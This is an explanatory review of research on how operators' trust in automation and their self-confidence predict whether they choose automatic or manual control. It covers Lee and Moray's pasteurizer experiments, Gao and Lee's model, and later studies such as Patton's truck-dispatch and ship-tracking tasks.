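Trust and self-confidence could rise together or move apart. A skilled operator who sets the steam well makes the automatic pump appear to work well, which would raise both ratings. But people also tend to credit themselves for success and blame something else for failure. An operator who does this would lose trust in the controller after a bad trial but keep her self-confidence. The rule can hold even if the ratings are related, as long as they differ often enough for the difference to predict which mode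 the operator chooses.

### From a difference to a choice

Lee and Moray modeled the choice with a logit function, which gives an S-shaped curve. The chance of automatic control is close to zero when self-confidence is far above trust, rises steeply where the two are similar, and levels off near 100 percent when trust is far above self-confidence. Taken literally, the rule would instead make the chance jump from zero to 100 percent as T − SC passes zero. Real choices are less exact because people mark rating scales roughly and have other reasons for choosing a mode.

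Gao and Lee report that operators usually spent either all or none of a trial in automatic control, so the curve relating automatic control to the difference between trust and self-confidence is best read as the probability that an operator chooses automatic control. A straight line would fit badly because it would predict more than 100 percent automatic control when the difference is large enough. It would also imply that an operator with a moderate difference splits each trial between the two modes, which operators seldom did.

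Gao and Lee write the function as

y = 100 ÷ (1 + e^(−s(x − b)))

where y is the percentage chance of automatic control and x is T − SC. The number s sets how steep the curve is, and b is the value of T − SC at which the two modes are equally likely. In their simulation of See's experiment, s was 5.13 and b was −0.09. Trust and self-confidence run roughly from 0 to 1 there, not from 1 to 10. These values give the following chances:

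| T − SC | Chance of automatic control |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 11% |
| −0.3 | 25% |
| −0.09 | 50% |
| 0 | 61% |
| 0.3 | 88% |
| 0.5 | 95% |

Operators in the simulation slightly favored automatic control when their trust in it equaled their self-confidence. At that point, where trust minus self-confidence (T − SC) is zero, the chance of choosing automatic control is 61 percent. Near the middle of the curve, raising T − SC by 0.1 increases that chance by about 13 percentage points.

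The curve accounts for 97 percent of the variance in the simulated choices. This is weak support for the rule, because Gao and Lee built the simulation so that operators choose according to T − SC. The fit does show that their model produces a curve of the same shape as the one Lee and Moray found in people.

A curve for a whole group can also hide how individuals behave. Suppose half the operators switch to automatic control as soon as T − SC rises above −2 on the ten-point scale, and the other half wait until it is above +2. Each operator follows a sharp rule, but the group's average chance of using automatic control is 50 percent everywhere between −2 and +2, just as it would be if every operator were undecided in that range. To distinguish uncertain operators from operators with different switching points, researchers have to model each person's choices from trial to trial.

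### Inertia and individual bias

Lee and Moray did this with an ARMAV model, the same type of time-series equation as their trust transfer function, but with use of automatic control as the outcome. Raeth and Reising, who adapted it for fighter cockpits, give its general form:

%Auto(t) = φ₁ %Auto(t−1) + A₁ (T − SC)(t) + A₂ (individual bias) + A₃ a(t)

Here %Auto(t) is the share of trial t that a controller spends in automatic mode, and %Auto(t−1) is the share for the previous trial. The weight φ₁ measures inertia, or how strongly present use depends on past use. The weight A₁ applies to the difference between trust and self-confidence. Individual bias is the operator's general acceptance of automation, and a(t) is what the other terms do not predict.

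To see how the parts work together, take a version with invented weights and ratings on the ten-point scale:

%Auto now = 0.6 × %Auto before + 10 × (T − SC) + bias

An operator with no preference for either mode has a bias of 20. If T − SC stays at zero, that operator's use of automatic control settles at 20 ÷ 0.4, or 50 percent. It settles at 100 percent if the difference stays at +2, and at zero if the difference stays at −2.

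Suppose this operator has been using only automatic control, with trust at 8 and self-confidence at 6. The controller develops a fault and trust falls to 5. T − SC changes from +2 to −1 and stays there.

| Trial | T − SC | Carried over from previous use | T − SC and bias | Predicted use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | +2 | 60 | +40 | 100% |
| 1 | −1 | 60 | +10 | 70% |
| 2 | −1 | 42 | +10 | 52% |
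| 3 | −1 | 31 | +10 | 41% |
| 4 | −1 | 25 | +10 | 35% |

The rule alone predicts manual control from the first trial with the fault. With inertia, manual control becomes more likely than automatic only on the third trial, and predicted use of automatic control eventually settles at 25 percent. A bigger loss of trust shortens the delay. If trust had fallen to 4, making the difference −2, predicted use would have dropped to 60 percent on the first trial and 36 percent on the second.

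Inertia delays a change of mode but fades with time, whereas individual bias persists. Suppose a second operator likes to run things by hand and has a bias of 4. She trusts the controller slightly more than herself, so her T − SC is +1, and the rule predicts automatic control. But her use of automatic control settles at (10 + 4) ÷ 0.4, or 35 percent. The operator without a preference would settle at 75 percent with the same ratings. The second operator's T − SC would have to exceed 1.6 before automatic control became her more likely choice. An operator with an equally strong preference for automation, and a bias of 36, would use it 65 percent of the time even with self-confidence one point above trust.

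Preferences like these may be one reason why trust predicted use so poorly when earlier studies compared one operator with another.

Inertia could come from habit, from waiting to see whether a fault will last, or from not noticing the fault. See's experiment suggests that noticing matters. Some of her participants heard a continuous sound that changed with the state of the plant, and others heard noise unrelated to it. Gao and Lee report less inertia in the use of automation among the group with the informative sound, which should not have happened if inertia were a fixed habit.

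Raeth and Reising's simulation shows how much the predicted use of automation depends on the model's weights, which they chose by judgment and did not test on pilots. They gave the difference between trust and self-confidence (T − SC) a weight of 0.80 for an experienced pilot and 0.33 for an inexperienced one, whom they assumed to be guided more by a general attitude to automation. In the simulated mission, the experienced pilot left 29 percent of the work to the automation during the first failure and 14 percent during the second, while the inexperienced pilot left 41 and 34 percent.

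If the model uses the experienced pilot's weights and a neutral attitude, a pilot whose trust equals his self-confidence would settle at less than 6 percent automatic control, though an even split would be more natural. The weights can't be read as estimates of how people behave on the pasteurizer plant.

### Which way were operators biased?

Published accounts differ on which mode operators preferred. Lee and Moray describe a bias toward manual control in their conference paper. Gao and Lee write that operators in this task tended to be biased toward automatic control, and cite both the 1994 paper and See's experiment.

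Both could be right, because they may concern different choices. The conference paper describes operators who were already controlling the plant by hand when things went wrong. Gao and Lee address how much people used automation overall. An operator can leave the automation on most of the time and still be very reluctant to give up manual control after taking over. The starting mode probably also contributed in See's experiment, since every trial began in automatic mode and anyone who did nothing counted as using automation.

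The reluctance to hand back control is the more worrying tendency. Improving the automatic controller, or persuading operators to trust it more, may not help much if they are overconfident in their manual control. Lee and Moray concluded in 1994 that designers should help operators judge both their own abilities and the automation's accurately.

### How much the model explains

In the earlier experiments, trust alone explained at most about half of the variance in use. The newer model explained more than that, even for the controller it fitted worst. But the comparison favors the newer model because it also uses the operator's previous behavior and a separate bias for each person, which would both help predict use even if trust and self-confidence had no effect.

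Another difficulty is that the equation relates an operator's use of automation during a trial to T − SC for the same trial, but operators gave their ratings after the trial ended. An operator who had just run the pump well by hand had a good reason to report high self-confidence. To forecast an operator's next move, an engineer would have to use ratings from the previous trial.

The faults partly reduce this problem because the experimenter decides when they occur. When operators leave automatic control after it becomes faulty, the fault must have set off the change. It's harder to show that the fault worked through trust. Operators might have compared the output they got in each mode and chosen the better mode, while their ratings followed the same comparison. If so, T − SC would still predict use very well, but changing how operators felt about the controller without changing its performance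 would not affect use.

Performance alone can't fully explain operators' choices, however, because operators with the same plant and the same faults chose differently. Individual bias was needed to explain the differences.

### The third and fourth experiments

A constant that differs for each operator can hide a model's failures, because it absorbs any steady difference between people. The third experiment in John Lee's dissertation gave the bias term some independent support, because the biases he estimated from operators' behavior corresponded to their general attitudes toward automation. The term therefore seems to reflect something operators already had before they used the plant, and a questionnaire about attitudes might roughly predict an operator's preference before the first trial.

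This experiment repeated the second experiment with different faults, and the time-series model again described how operators used the automation. The result matters because an equation with several adjustable weights can fit one set of faults but do badly with another.

In the fourth experiment, Lee studied the information operators used to control the plant rather than their choice of mode. Operators looked more often at automation they did not trust, as Muir and Moray's operators had. Trust therefore seems to affect how people supervise a controller even when low trust does not lead them to switch it off. An operator with strong inertia or liking for automation might respond to a loss of trust only by watching the controller more closely.

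Lee also studied the order in which operators looked at things, using a first-order transition analysis. This gives the probability that an operator will check each item next, based only on the item just checked. For example, one operator might usually move from the vat level to the pump rate and then to the heater temperature, while another might go back and forth between two temperatures. Certain patterns were associated with poor performance.

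A related paper, *Operators' Monitoring Patterns and Fault Recovery in the Supervisory Control*, describes how operators monitored a simulated pasteurization plant. Operators who ran the plant well both with and without faults looked at it frequently, coordinated their control actions, and did not fixate on one small part of it. Those who did badly when faults occurred looked less often, did not coordinate their actions, and concentrated on a few variables. These patterns appeared during normal operation, before any fault occurred. All the operators had the same displays and automation, so the differences must have come from the people, and the paper suggests attitudes, motivation and training as possible reasons.

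### Self-confidence on the rebuilt plant

In Study III, Jieun Lee repeated Muir and Moray's experiment with engineering students on a rebuilt version of the milk plant. She added ratings of self-confidence, which the original lacked, so her data can be used to check the rule that operators tend to choose automatic control when their trust exceeds their self-confidence. Her ten operators kept the pump in automatic mode about 31 percent of the time when their trust was higher, and about 25 percent when their self-confidence was higher.

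The difference is in the direction that the rule predicts, but it is very small. Operators ran the pump by hand more than two thirds of the time even when they trusted the automatic controller more than themselves. Since average use of automatic mode across the study was about 27 percent, trust must have exceeded self-confidence in roughly three runs out of ten, assuming no ties. The rule would then have predicted the right mode for about 60 percent of the operating time, whereas always guessing "manual" would have been right for 73 percent.

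The study also can't rule out that the rule holds. It had 90 runs, nine for each operator, and on the same assumption trust was higher in about 28 of them. A difference of six percentage points over 28 runs is less than two full runs in automatic mode. One operator who preferred automation could have produced that difference or hidden a larger one. Many of these operators chose a mode and kept to it, so their nine runs are closer to one observation than to nine.

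The ratings also gave the rule little basis for predicting which mode operators would choose. Trust and self-confidence had a correlation of about 0.6, so operators who rated one highly tended to rate the other highly too. The gap between them was therefore often small, and a slightly careless mark on either rating line could change which was higher. Jieun Lee varied the accuracy of the pump and its display, but did not impair manual and automatic control separately, as Lee and Moray had done to drive the two ratings apart.

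## Did later models of changing trust confirm the time-series results?

Later studies confirmed the time-series results only in part. They support the claims that past experience with a machine continues to affect people's trust in it and that a failure usually lowers trust by more than a success raises it. They give weaker support to the claim that use of automation follows changes in trust minus self-confidence (T − SC) after a delay, because the evidence comes mainly from a simulation of the same kind of plant. The sizes of the effects also vary so much between tasks that engineers can't apply Lee and Moray's coefficients to other machines.

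### How Gao and Lee's model works

Lee and Moray's equations describe how ratings and choices go together over time, but not how an operator reaches a decision. To model the decision itself, Gao and Lee started from decision field theory, which the psychologists Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend published in 1993. In that theory, a person's attention moves between the possible outcomes of each option, and a preference builds up until it passes a threshold and the person chooses. The original theory covers a single decision. Plant operators make many, and each one affects what they see next, so Gao and Lee linked the decisions in a loop:

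1. The operator has one belief about how well the automatic controller works and another about how well manual control works. While the operator can observe a mode, the belief about it moves toward the truth. Otherwise it drifts slowly back to the operator's initial belief.
2. Trust moves part of the way toward the belief about the controller, and self-confidence moves part of the way toward the belief about manual control.
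3. The operator's preference for automatic control is T − SC.
4. The operator changes mode only if the preference passes a threshold on the other side of zero.
5. The mode then determines what the operator can observe at the next step.

For a mode that the operator can observe, the first two steps are:

belief now = belief before + (true capability − belief before) ÷ b

trust now = (1 − s) × trust before + s × belief now

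When the display is clear, b is 1 and the operator learns the true capability at once. A larger b means slower learning. The number s sets how fast trust follows belief, so 1 − s is the inertia of trust. Gao and Lee also add random variation to trust and self-confidence.

The table shows one operator without the random variation. It uses two of Gao and Lee's values, 2 for b and 0.5 for s, and a threshold of 0.25, close to their 0.27. The capabilities are made up. The controller's is 1 normally and 0.2 during a fault, and self-confidence stays at 0.65.

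| Step | Controller | Belief about controller | Trust | T − SC | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Working | 1.00 | 1.00 | +0.35 | Automatic |
| 1 | Faulty | 0.60 | 0.80 | +0.15 | Automatic |
| 2 | Faulty | 0.40 | 0.60 | −0.05 | Automatic |
| 3 | Faulty | 0.30 | 0.45 | −0.20 | Automatic |
| 4 | Faulty | 0.25 | 0.35 | −0.30 | Manual |
| 5 | Working | 0.63 | 0.49 | −0.16 | Manual |
| 6 | Working | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.00 | Manual |
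| 7 | Working | 0.91 | 0.78 | +0.13 | Manual |
| 8 | Working | 0.95 | 0.87 | +0.22 | Manual |
| 9 | Working | 0.98 | 0.92 | +0.27 | Automatic |

In Gao and Lee's model, trust drops below self-confidence at step 2, but the simulated operator takes over only at step 4. After the repair, trust is higher than self-confidence from step 7, but the operator waits until step 9 to switch back. Lee and Moray's linear equation also produces a delay, but by predicting intermediate shares of automatic control. Gao and Lee's simulated operator uses one mode fully and then the other, as real operators mostly did.

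The loop also explains how using automation affects what the operator can learn about it, which the linear equation leaves out. The table assumes that the operator can see how the controller is doing even in manual mode. Gao and Lee's example is an air traffic controller, who can watch the radar without acting on it. But a person can judge a photocopier's automatic sorter only by using it. If the pump controller were like the sorter, the operator in the table would learn nothing about the repair after taking over, and would return to automatic control only as belief drifted back to its initial level. At Gao and Lee's rate of 2 percent of the gap per step, this would take about 100 steps instead of five, though random variation would sometimes shorten the wait.

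Gao and Lee suggest that this is why experiments on recovery have produced different results. In Lee and Moray's first experiment, trust in the pump did not recover fully, whereas participants in two other studies went back to automation as soon as it worked again. The explanation is plausible, but Gao and Lee offered it after the results were known and supported it with a simulation. An experimenter could test it by having operators run the pump by hand and showing half of them what the automatic controller would be doing.

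### What the pasteurizer data required

Gao and Lee simulated 100 operators and compared their choices with those of the people in See's pasteurizer experiment. Over 28 trials, the model accounted for 74 to 79 percent of the variance in automation use, depending on the experimental condition. In three comparisons, its predicted trust correlated with the average ratings at 0.73 to 0.90. The correlations for self-confidence were 0.82 and 0.86 in two comparisons but only 0.47 in the third, where one participant's self-confidence fell drastically as soon as manual control became faulty.

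These figures show that the model can describe the data, but they don't test it on new data. Gao and Lee chose some of the model's values to fit the same experiment. They took the value for the inertia of trust from Lee and Moray's 1992 work, so the model assumes inertia and can't independently confirm it.

Their checks on individual parameters are more revealing. In the condition with an informative sound and manual faults first, they changed one value at a time and recalculated the fit:

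| Version of the model | Variance in use explained |
|---|---|
| Chosen values | 79% |
| Trust follows belief immediately | 77% |
| Beliefs follow true capability immediately | 80% |
| Trust ignores new evidence | 38% |
| No threshold | 6% |
| Very high threshold | 4% |

Removing the inertia of trust from Gao and Lee's model made almost no difference to its fit, and neither did letting the simulated operators learn the controller's capability immediately. Gao and Lee do not report a version with both delays removed, so the model may still need one of them to fit the data. But removing the threshold ruined the fit, because the simulated operators then switched modes repeatedly within a trial. The model clearly needed a reluctance to switch modes. An engineer who sees an operator leave a faulty controller on therefore can't conclude that the operator still trusts it.

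### How long does an old impression last?

Dekarske and colleagues tested the effect of past experience on a different task. Eighty people, mostly young women, searched a hidden grid for odd circles alongside an automatic searcher, which reported 20, 50 or 100 percent of those it found. The searcher's capability varied from trial to trial for one group, while the other group worked with one capability for 21 trials before it changed.

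The researchers first predicted trust from the searcher's capability alone, then added earlier trust ratings in a time-series model. On a scale from 0 to 1, adding the ratings reduced the typical error from 0.097 to 0.067 in the first group and from 0.062 to 0.048 in the second. Earlier ratings therefore improved the predictions in both groups, and more so in the first, where capability kept changing.

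The fitted models did not transfer well between groups. When the researchers used the first group's model to predict trust in the second, its error was 0.067, slightly higher than that of the regression with no memory. The second group's model predicted trust in the first with an error of 0.094, only slightly lower than the regression's. Both groups did the same task with the same searchers, so the difference must come from the order of the trials or from the people. Dekarske and colleagues see signs in the coefficients that the models partly reflect the experiment's repeating cycle of conditions rather than human memory.

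*Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability* (Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues, 2024) examined slower changes. Ninety-eight people judged whether pictures contained more blue or more orange, with advice from an automatic aid. The colors were in a ratio of 51 to 49. Over 300 trials, the aid's reliability rose from 50 to 100 percent for one group and fell from 100 to 50 percent for the other, in steps of 10 points. Participants rated their trust and self-confidence every ten trials.

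Trust fell with some delay in the group whose aid got worse, as inertia would predict, but it also fell in the group whose aid got better. Lee and Moray's equation can't produce the second decline from the aid's performance, because in the equation better performance always raises trust. Participants in that group nevertheless answered more accurately as the aid improved, so they were probably still using its advice.

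In a second experiment, 49 people began with an aid that was 70 percent reliable and reached 100 percent in the fourth block. Their trust rose until then and stayed level afterwards. Rittenberg and colleagues conclude that people should start using automation only once it is reasonably reliable, since trust may not recover from a bad start. But this group began with lower trust than the group whose aid was right only half the time, which is odd if a bad first impression explains the difference. The researchers also recruited this group separately, so it may have differed in other ways.

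Average self-confidence did not differ reliably between the rising and falling groups in the first experiment. It rose above its initial level once people started the main task, and in the second experiment it continued to rise. The more confident people were in their own judgment, the more their trust depended on the aid's reliability, probably because nobody told them which answers were correct. When a person sees blue and the aid recommends orange, the disagreement is a reason to distrust the aid only if the person is confident in what they saw.

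Two follow-up studies by members of the same group did not replicate the decline. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, asked people to answer before seeing the advice, then let them change their answer. Among the 80 participants in the analysis, trust and self-confidence stayed flat whether reliability rose or fell. Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, told 80 participants the correct answer after every trial, which should have made changes in reliability easy to notice, but both again stayed flat.

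In the 2025 study, people who started with the reliable aid trusted it more throughout, even after its reliability had dropped below that of the other group's aid. If this is right, first impressions can last for hundreds of trials. On Lee and Moray's figures, inertia would preserve less than half a percent of an initial difference in trust after ten trials. But the test of the group difference has 452 degrees of freedom, far too many for 80 people. It seems to count each person's six blocks as independent observations, which makes the statistical evidence weaker than it looks.

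Conversation with colleagues could also make differences in trust persist. In Lee and Moray's equation, two operators who see the same performance and faults soon reach the same level of trust. In *Modeling Automation Trust Diffusion in Teams* (2026), Renata and Lee simulated teams whose members learn from the automation and also talk to one another about it. Members' trust did not settle at similar levels, which they report is consistent with data from people. They were interested in long missions, such as deep space exploration, where small early differences would have months to grow.

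### Do failures count for more than successes?

Lee and Moray's data can't settle this, because their pump faults were much larger than the gradual gains in output. A fairer comparison needs successes and failures of the same size. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* reports such an experiment, in which each trial included one piece of advice, either right or wrong.

Seventy-five people looked at 150 pictures and then did 40 recognition trials. On each trial they chose which of two pictures they had seen before, received a recommendation from an aid that was 70, 80 or 90 percent reliable, and gave a final answer. They then learned whether that answer was correct and rated their trust from 0 to 100. The table gives the average change in trust from one trial to the next.

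| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Two other combinations, such as changing a right answer to a wrong one against correct advice, were too rare to analyze. In the remaining combinations, wrong advice lowered trust about three times as much as right advice raised it. This difference held even though some participants saw 12 failures in 40 trials, whereas earlier studies had included only one or two.

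People also judged the aid by whether their own final answer was right, not only by its accuracy. Trust in the aid fell by 5.0 points when wrong advice led someone to abandon a right answer, but by only 3.7 when the person ignored the advice and answered correctly. Psychologists call this outcome bias, because the advice was equally bad in both cases but people judged it less harshly when it did no harm. When the advice was right, the final result made no significant difference.

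The experimenters also expected a contrast effect, in which people judge the aid against their own performance. Right advice did raise trust more when the person's first answer was wrong (1.9 points) than when it was right (1.2). Wrong advice seemed to lower trust more when the person's first answer was right, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = .07).

A threefold difference could arise even if people give successes and failures equal weight. Suppose that someone's trust is 75 and that each recommendation moves it 5 percent of the way toward 100 if right, or toward zero if wrong. This is Gao and Lee's trust equation with an s of 0.05. Right advice adds 1.25 points and wrong advice subtracts 3.75, almost exactly the changes among people who answered correctly throughout. Wrong advice has the larger effect because trust that is already high is further from zero than from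 100.

To test whether failures carry extra weight, researchers would have to compare successes and failures that are equally far from the person's current trust. Someone who weighted both equally would gain and lose the same amount of trust at a rating of 50, but at 25 a success would change their trust more than a failure would. The average changes in the experiment can't show whether failures carry extra weight because most participants trusted the aid fairly well, with final ratings averaging 57, 74 and 82 for the three levels of reliability.

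Either way, a designer whose users already trust a machine should expect one visible error to undo the effect of about three successes.

### Does use follow trust minus self-confidence?

Gao and Lee's threshold accounts well for delayed switching on the pasteurizer plant. Williams, Yuh and Jain (2023), in *A Computational Model of Coupled Human Trust and Self-confidence Dynamics*, used a different task and questioned whether T − SC predicts use well. Their participants steered a penguin past six obstacles in a computer game. An "automation assistant" multiplied their mouse movements by a factor between 0.7 and 1.5, which helped some players and hindered others. Before each of ten rounds, players decided whether to turn it on, and after each round they rated their trust and self-confidence. The factor changed after the fifth round. The analysis covers 340 people recruited online.

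The model puts each player in one of four hidden states, combining high or low trust with high or low self-confidence. Three inputs can move a player to another state: whether collisions went up, down or stayed the same, whether the round took more or less time, and whether the assistant's factor was low, medium or high. The model infers the state from the player's choices about the assistant and ratings of self-confidence. It gives these chances of turning the assistant on:

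| | Low self-confidence | High self-confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Low trust | 51% | 10% |
| High trust | 50% | 89% |

In the model, the most frequent users of the assistant had high trust and high self-confidence. The simple rule predicts the most use when trust is high and self-confidence is low, but players with that combination were no more likely to use the assistant than to leave it off. Trust made a large difference to use only among self-confident players.

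Williams and colleagues compared the two approaches using a measure on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Their model scored 0.72 for players' choices, and a rule based on the difference between the two ratings scored 0.58. The comparison is lopsided because the new model has 152 adjustable values and uses the player's earlier choices, while the rule uses only the two ratings. It also doesn't test Lee and Moray's full model, which included previous use and individual bias. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from the score alone which part of their model improved the prediction.

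They also asked whether trust and self-confidence affect each other. With performance held constant, players who differed by 100 points in trust differed by about 24 points in self-confidence. But players gave both ratings after the same round, so this does not show that one changed the other.

The changes between hidden states suggest that self-confidence mostly influences trust, rather than the reverse. When a player with low trust does better in both collisions and time while the assistant's factor is low, the model gives a 99.8 percent chance of moving to high trust if the player's self-confidence is also low, perhaps because the player credits the assistant. The chance is 0.1 percent if self-confidence is high. Trust had a smaller effect on self-confidence. It shifted the chance of a change in self-confidence by up to 34 percentage points, but self-confidence was more likely to stay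 the same than to change in all 72 combinations of state and input.

Some of the results for players with low self-confidence are hard to believe. When their trust was low and both measures of performance got worse, the model gives them at least a 98 percent chance of moving to high trust. Williams and colleagues suggest that these players blamed themselves, but a technical explanation is at least as likely. The model identifies trust states from players' choices, not their trust ratings. Among players with low self-confidence, those choices are practically the same in both states (51 and 50 percent), so they provide little evidence of which state a player is in. The data are also sparse, with an average of about 43 observed changes for each of the 72 combinations.

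The penguin experiment can't test the delay in use directly, because its model has no separate term for previous use. Holland and colleagues' color task offers a more direct challenge. They measured how often people adopted the aid's answer after first disagreeing with it. People tended to switch more often when reliability rose and less often when it fell, although average trust and self-confidence hardly changed. The two trends differed significantly from each other, but neither was significant by itself. If the result holds up, use can change without an earlier change in T − SC. People may notice that an aid is more helpful in a particular case without revising their general opinion of it.

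### Which numbers belong only to the plant?

Lee and Moray's inertia of 0.57 is specific to the plant because it depends on what counts as a trial. The calculation for the picture task used a much higher inertia, 0.95, but the two memories may not be very different in clock time. A recognition trial took about 13 seconds, while each trial in See's pasteurizer experiment lasted four minutes. After four minutes, or 18 recognition trials, about 40 percent of an old impression would remain. Gao and Lee borrowed a value of 0.5 from Lee and Moray, but their simulated operators can change mode several times within a trial, so the same value may represent a shorter memory in their model.

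The weights for faults and output are even more specific. When automation gives a wrong recommendation or an unhelpful mouse setting, there is no equivalent of a 30 percent pump error. Gao and Lee's threshold of 0.27 also depends on their scale for trust and on how much random variation they added. Researchers modeling another machine can keep the general form, in which new evidence changes an existing level of trust, but they have to estimate every number again.

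Models of changing trust may also need separate parameter estimates for different kinds of people. Dekarske and colleagues describe work that sorts participants into those who update their trust steadily with the evidence, those whose trust swings back and forth, and those who remain disbelievers. An equation fitted to the average of these groups might not describe any of them well.

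## Does the rule predict who switches automation on in other experiments?

Other experiments support the rule only loosely. People who trust automation more than themselves tend to switch it on more often. In a warehouse task with about 150 students, the ratings differed clearly between those who used the automation and those who never did. In a ship-tracking task with 50 people, the relationship was weak enough to be due to chance. Some of the newest studies, of pilots and drivers, left self-confidence out of the analysis, so they tested only the part of the rule about trust.

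A good test needs a task that people can either do themselves or hand over to automation, and ratings of both trust and self-confidence taken before they choose. The warehouse and ship experiments had such a task and both ratings, but the ratings did not come before the choice.

### A machine or a person as partner

Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000), in *The dynamics of trust*, ran two experiments in which operators of a simulated process divided the work with either an automatic controller or another person, in otherwise equivalent situations. In the first experiment, trust was related to task allocation in the same way for both kinds of partner, but more weakly when the partner was human. The similarity supports Muir's decision to borrow from theories of trust between people.

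The second experiment suggests a reason. Operators' allocation of tasks depended heavily on how trustworthy they thought their partner would find them when they worked with another person, but not when they worked with automation. An operator who has just burned a batch of milk might give up the pump because he expects a colleague to think badly of him, but he would not have that worry with a pump controller. A rule based only on trust and self-confidence leaves out this concern, so it may suit machines better than people.

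### Faults that leave little time

Neville Moray, Toshiyuki Inagaki and Makoto Itoh (2000) studied how people manage faults when time is short. They found that the reliability of the automation changed operators' trust in it but not their self-confidence. The rule therefore predicts that operators will use the automation more when it is more reliable. However, this finding is about operators' ratings and does not show that they changed what they did.

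In an emergency, it may also be unwise to leave the choice to the operator. Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999), in *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety*, discussed automation that can change its own level of authority and make decisions when time is critical. They thought safety required such automation but were unsure whether people would accept it, so they analyzed subjects' ratings of trust in it. If a machine can take control by itself, T − SC no longer determines which mode is running, though it might still affect whether operators tolerate the machine doing so.

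### Riley's experiments and a route planner

In Victor Riley's experiments of the mid-1990s, people could turn automation on or off. Patton reports that self-confidence influenced their choices, and that they were less likely to use the automation when their self-confidence exceeded their trust. But their self-confidence was a poor guide to how well they did the task, and their accuracy without automation did not correlate with how much they used it. Patton also points out that Riley varied many things at once, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one.

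Riley thought that predicting automation use required more than comparing two ratings. In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley (1997) concluded that trust, mental workload and risk can all influence whether people use automation, but that these factors interact and people differ so much that use is difficult to predict.

Peter de Vries, Cees Midden and Don Bouwhuis (2003) studied the question using a route-planning task in which participants could choose to use an automatic planner. According to Patton, their results also fit the rule, because people used the planner more when their trust in it was high relative to their self-confidence. As in Riley's work, participants who did badly when planning by hand were no more likely to use the planner than those who did well.

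Participants in the route-planning study used the planner more when it was more reliable, as the rule predicts if reliability raises trust and leaves self-confidence unchanged. But Patton cites a 2016 study by Chavaillaz and colleagues in which reliability did not affect which level of automation people chose, even though one option was no automation. People tended to pick one level and stay with it. Someone who does this may well notice that the automation has become less reliable, and trust it less, without changing the level. The inertia Lee and Moray described therefore seems to occur outside the pasteurizer plant too, and it can hide the effect of a change in trust.

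Practice may make people switch more often. Patton describes a 1995 study by Harris and colleagues in which people with seven hours of training changed automation levels more often than newcomers did, partly because switching took them less mental effort. The study had only ten participants.

### An alert for departing trucks

Patton's first experiment is a larger and simpler test. She recruited 155 undergraduates, removed five, and reports most of her comparisons for 143. Each participant did two tasks at once on a split screen. On one side, packages filled a truck over 19 to 29 seconds, and then the participant had three seconds to click a "Dispatch" button. On the other, the participant had four seconds to match a package's four-letter code to one of four options.

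The automation was an alert for the first task. It put the word "DISPATCH" over the truck in large red letters when the truck was full, but the participant still had to click the button. Out of every 15 trucks, it missed one and raised a false alarm for another, which made it about 86 percent reliable.

Participants did one block of trials with the alert and one without it, then chose whether to have it on for a third block. They did this twice, once with an easy matching task and once with a hard one, so each person made two choices. After each third block, they rated their trust and self-confidence on ten-point scales. Four questions from Lee and Moray measured trust, and one question measured how confident participants were that they could do the truck task without automation.

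Patton divided the participants into those who turned the alert on never, once, or both times. Those who never used it had the largest excess of self-confidence over trust, and those who used it both times had the smallest. All three groups differed in the direction the rule predicts, though the difference between those who used the alert once and those who used it twice was only borderline significant (p = .05).

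People who never used the alert trusted it less than the others did, but trust did not differ between those who used it once and those who used it twice. Self-confidence was highest among people who never used the alert, lower among those who used it once, and lowest among those who used it twice. In this task, distrust seems to have kept people from using the alert at all, but a model based on trust alone would not have distinguished occasional users from regular ones.

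The rule does worse if the dividing line is zero, where trust equals self-confidence. Average self-confidence was about one point higher than average trust, yet people turned the alert on in about 58 percent of their choices, probably because they lose little by having it on. Someone who puts a pump in automatic mode gives up manual control of it, but someone who turns on a dispatch alert can keep watching the truck and ignore the alert when it is wrong. People may therefore accept the alert even when they trust themselves more. The gap between trust and self-confidence at which people switch should depend on what they give up by switching.

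The timing of the ratings is a more serious weakness. Patton asked about trust and self-confidence after the choice so that the questions would not prompt people to think about trust while deciding. But participants who turned the alert down then spent another block dispatching trucks by hand. The extra practice, and perhaps a wish to justify their decision, could have raised their self-confidence. Their choices may therefore have caused part of the difference between the groups.

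Each participant gave ratings after the first choice and then made a second one, so a researcher could check whether those ratings predict the second choice, and whether they predict it better than the first choice alone does.

### Looking for hostile ships

Patton's second experiment used a harder task and automation that gave advice on the task itself. Fifty people recruited online each steered a ship on a screen that also showed 5, 10, 15 or 20 others. One of these was hostile and was either hunting the participant's ship, by moving to close the distance, or shadowing it, by copying its moves. The other ships patrolled in rectangles or headed for the place where the participant had started. Participants made between 6 and 35 moves and then had to identify the hostile ship and its behavior.

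A machine-learning aid outlined suspicious ships in yellow when its confidence was at least 50 percent and in red when it was at least 75 percent. At the end of a trial, the aid highlighted the right ship 74 percent of the time on average, sometimes along with others.

Participants completed 16 trials by hand, 16 with the aid, and finally 8 in which they could turn the aid on. It was off by default, and they had to decide by the end of their sixth move.

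| Other ships | Correct without the aid | Correct with the aid | Improvement | Use of the aid when optional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 36% | 54% | 18 points | 52% |
| 10 | 28% | 39% | 11 points | 55% |
| 15 | 26% | 43% | 17 points | 59% |
| 20 | 16% | 35% | 19 points | 63% |

(Patton also gives a figure of 67 percent for overall use. The rates in the table average 57 percent, and each level of difficulty made up a quarter of the trials, so the lower figure is probably the right one.)

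The evidence for the rule is much weaker here. The correlation between T − SC and use of the aid was 0.27 (p = .06). With 50 people, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from just below zero to about 0.51, so the data are also compatible with no relationship, although Patton treats the result as agreeing with the first experiment. Some participants with high trust and low self-confidence never used the aid, and some with the opposite ratings used it.

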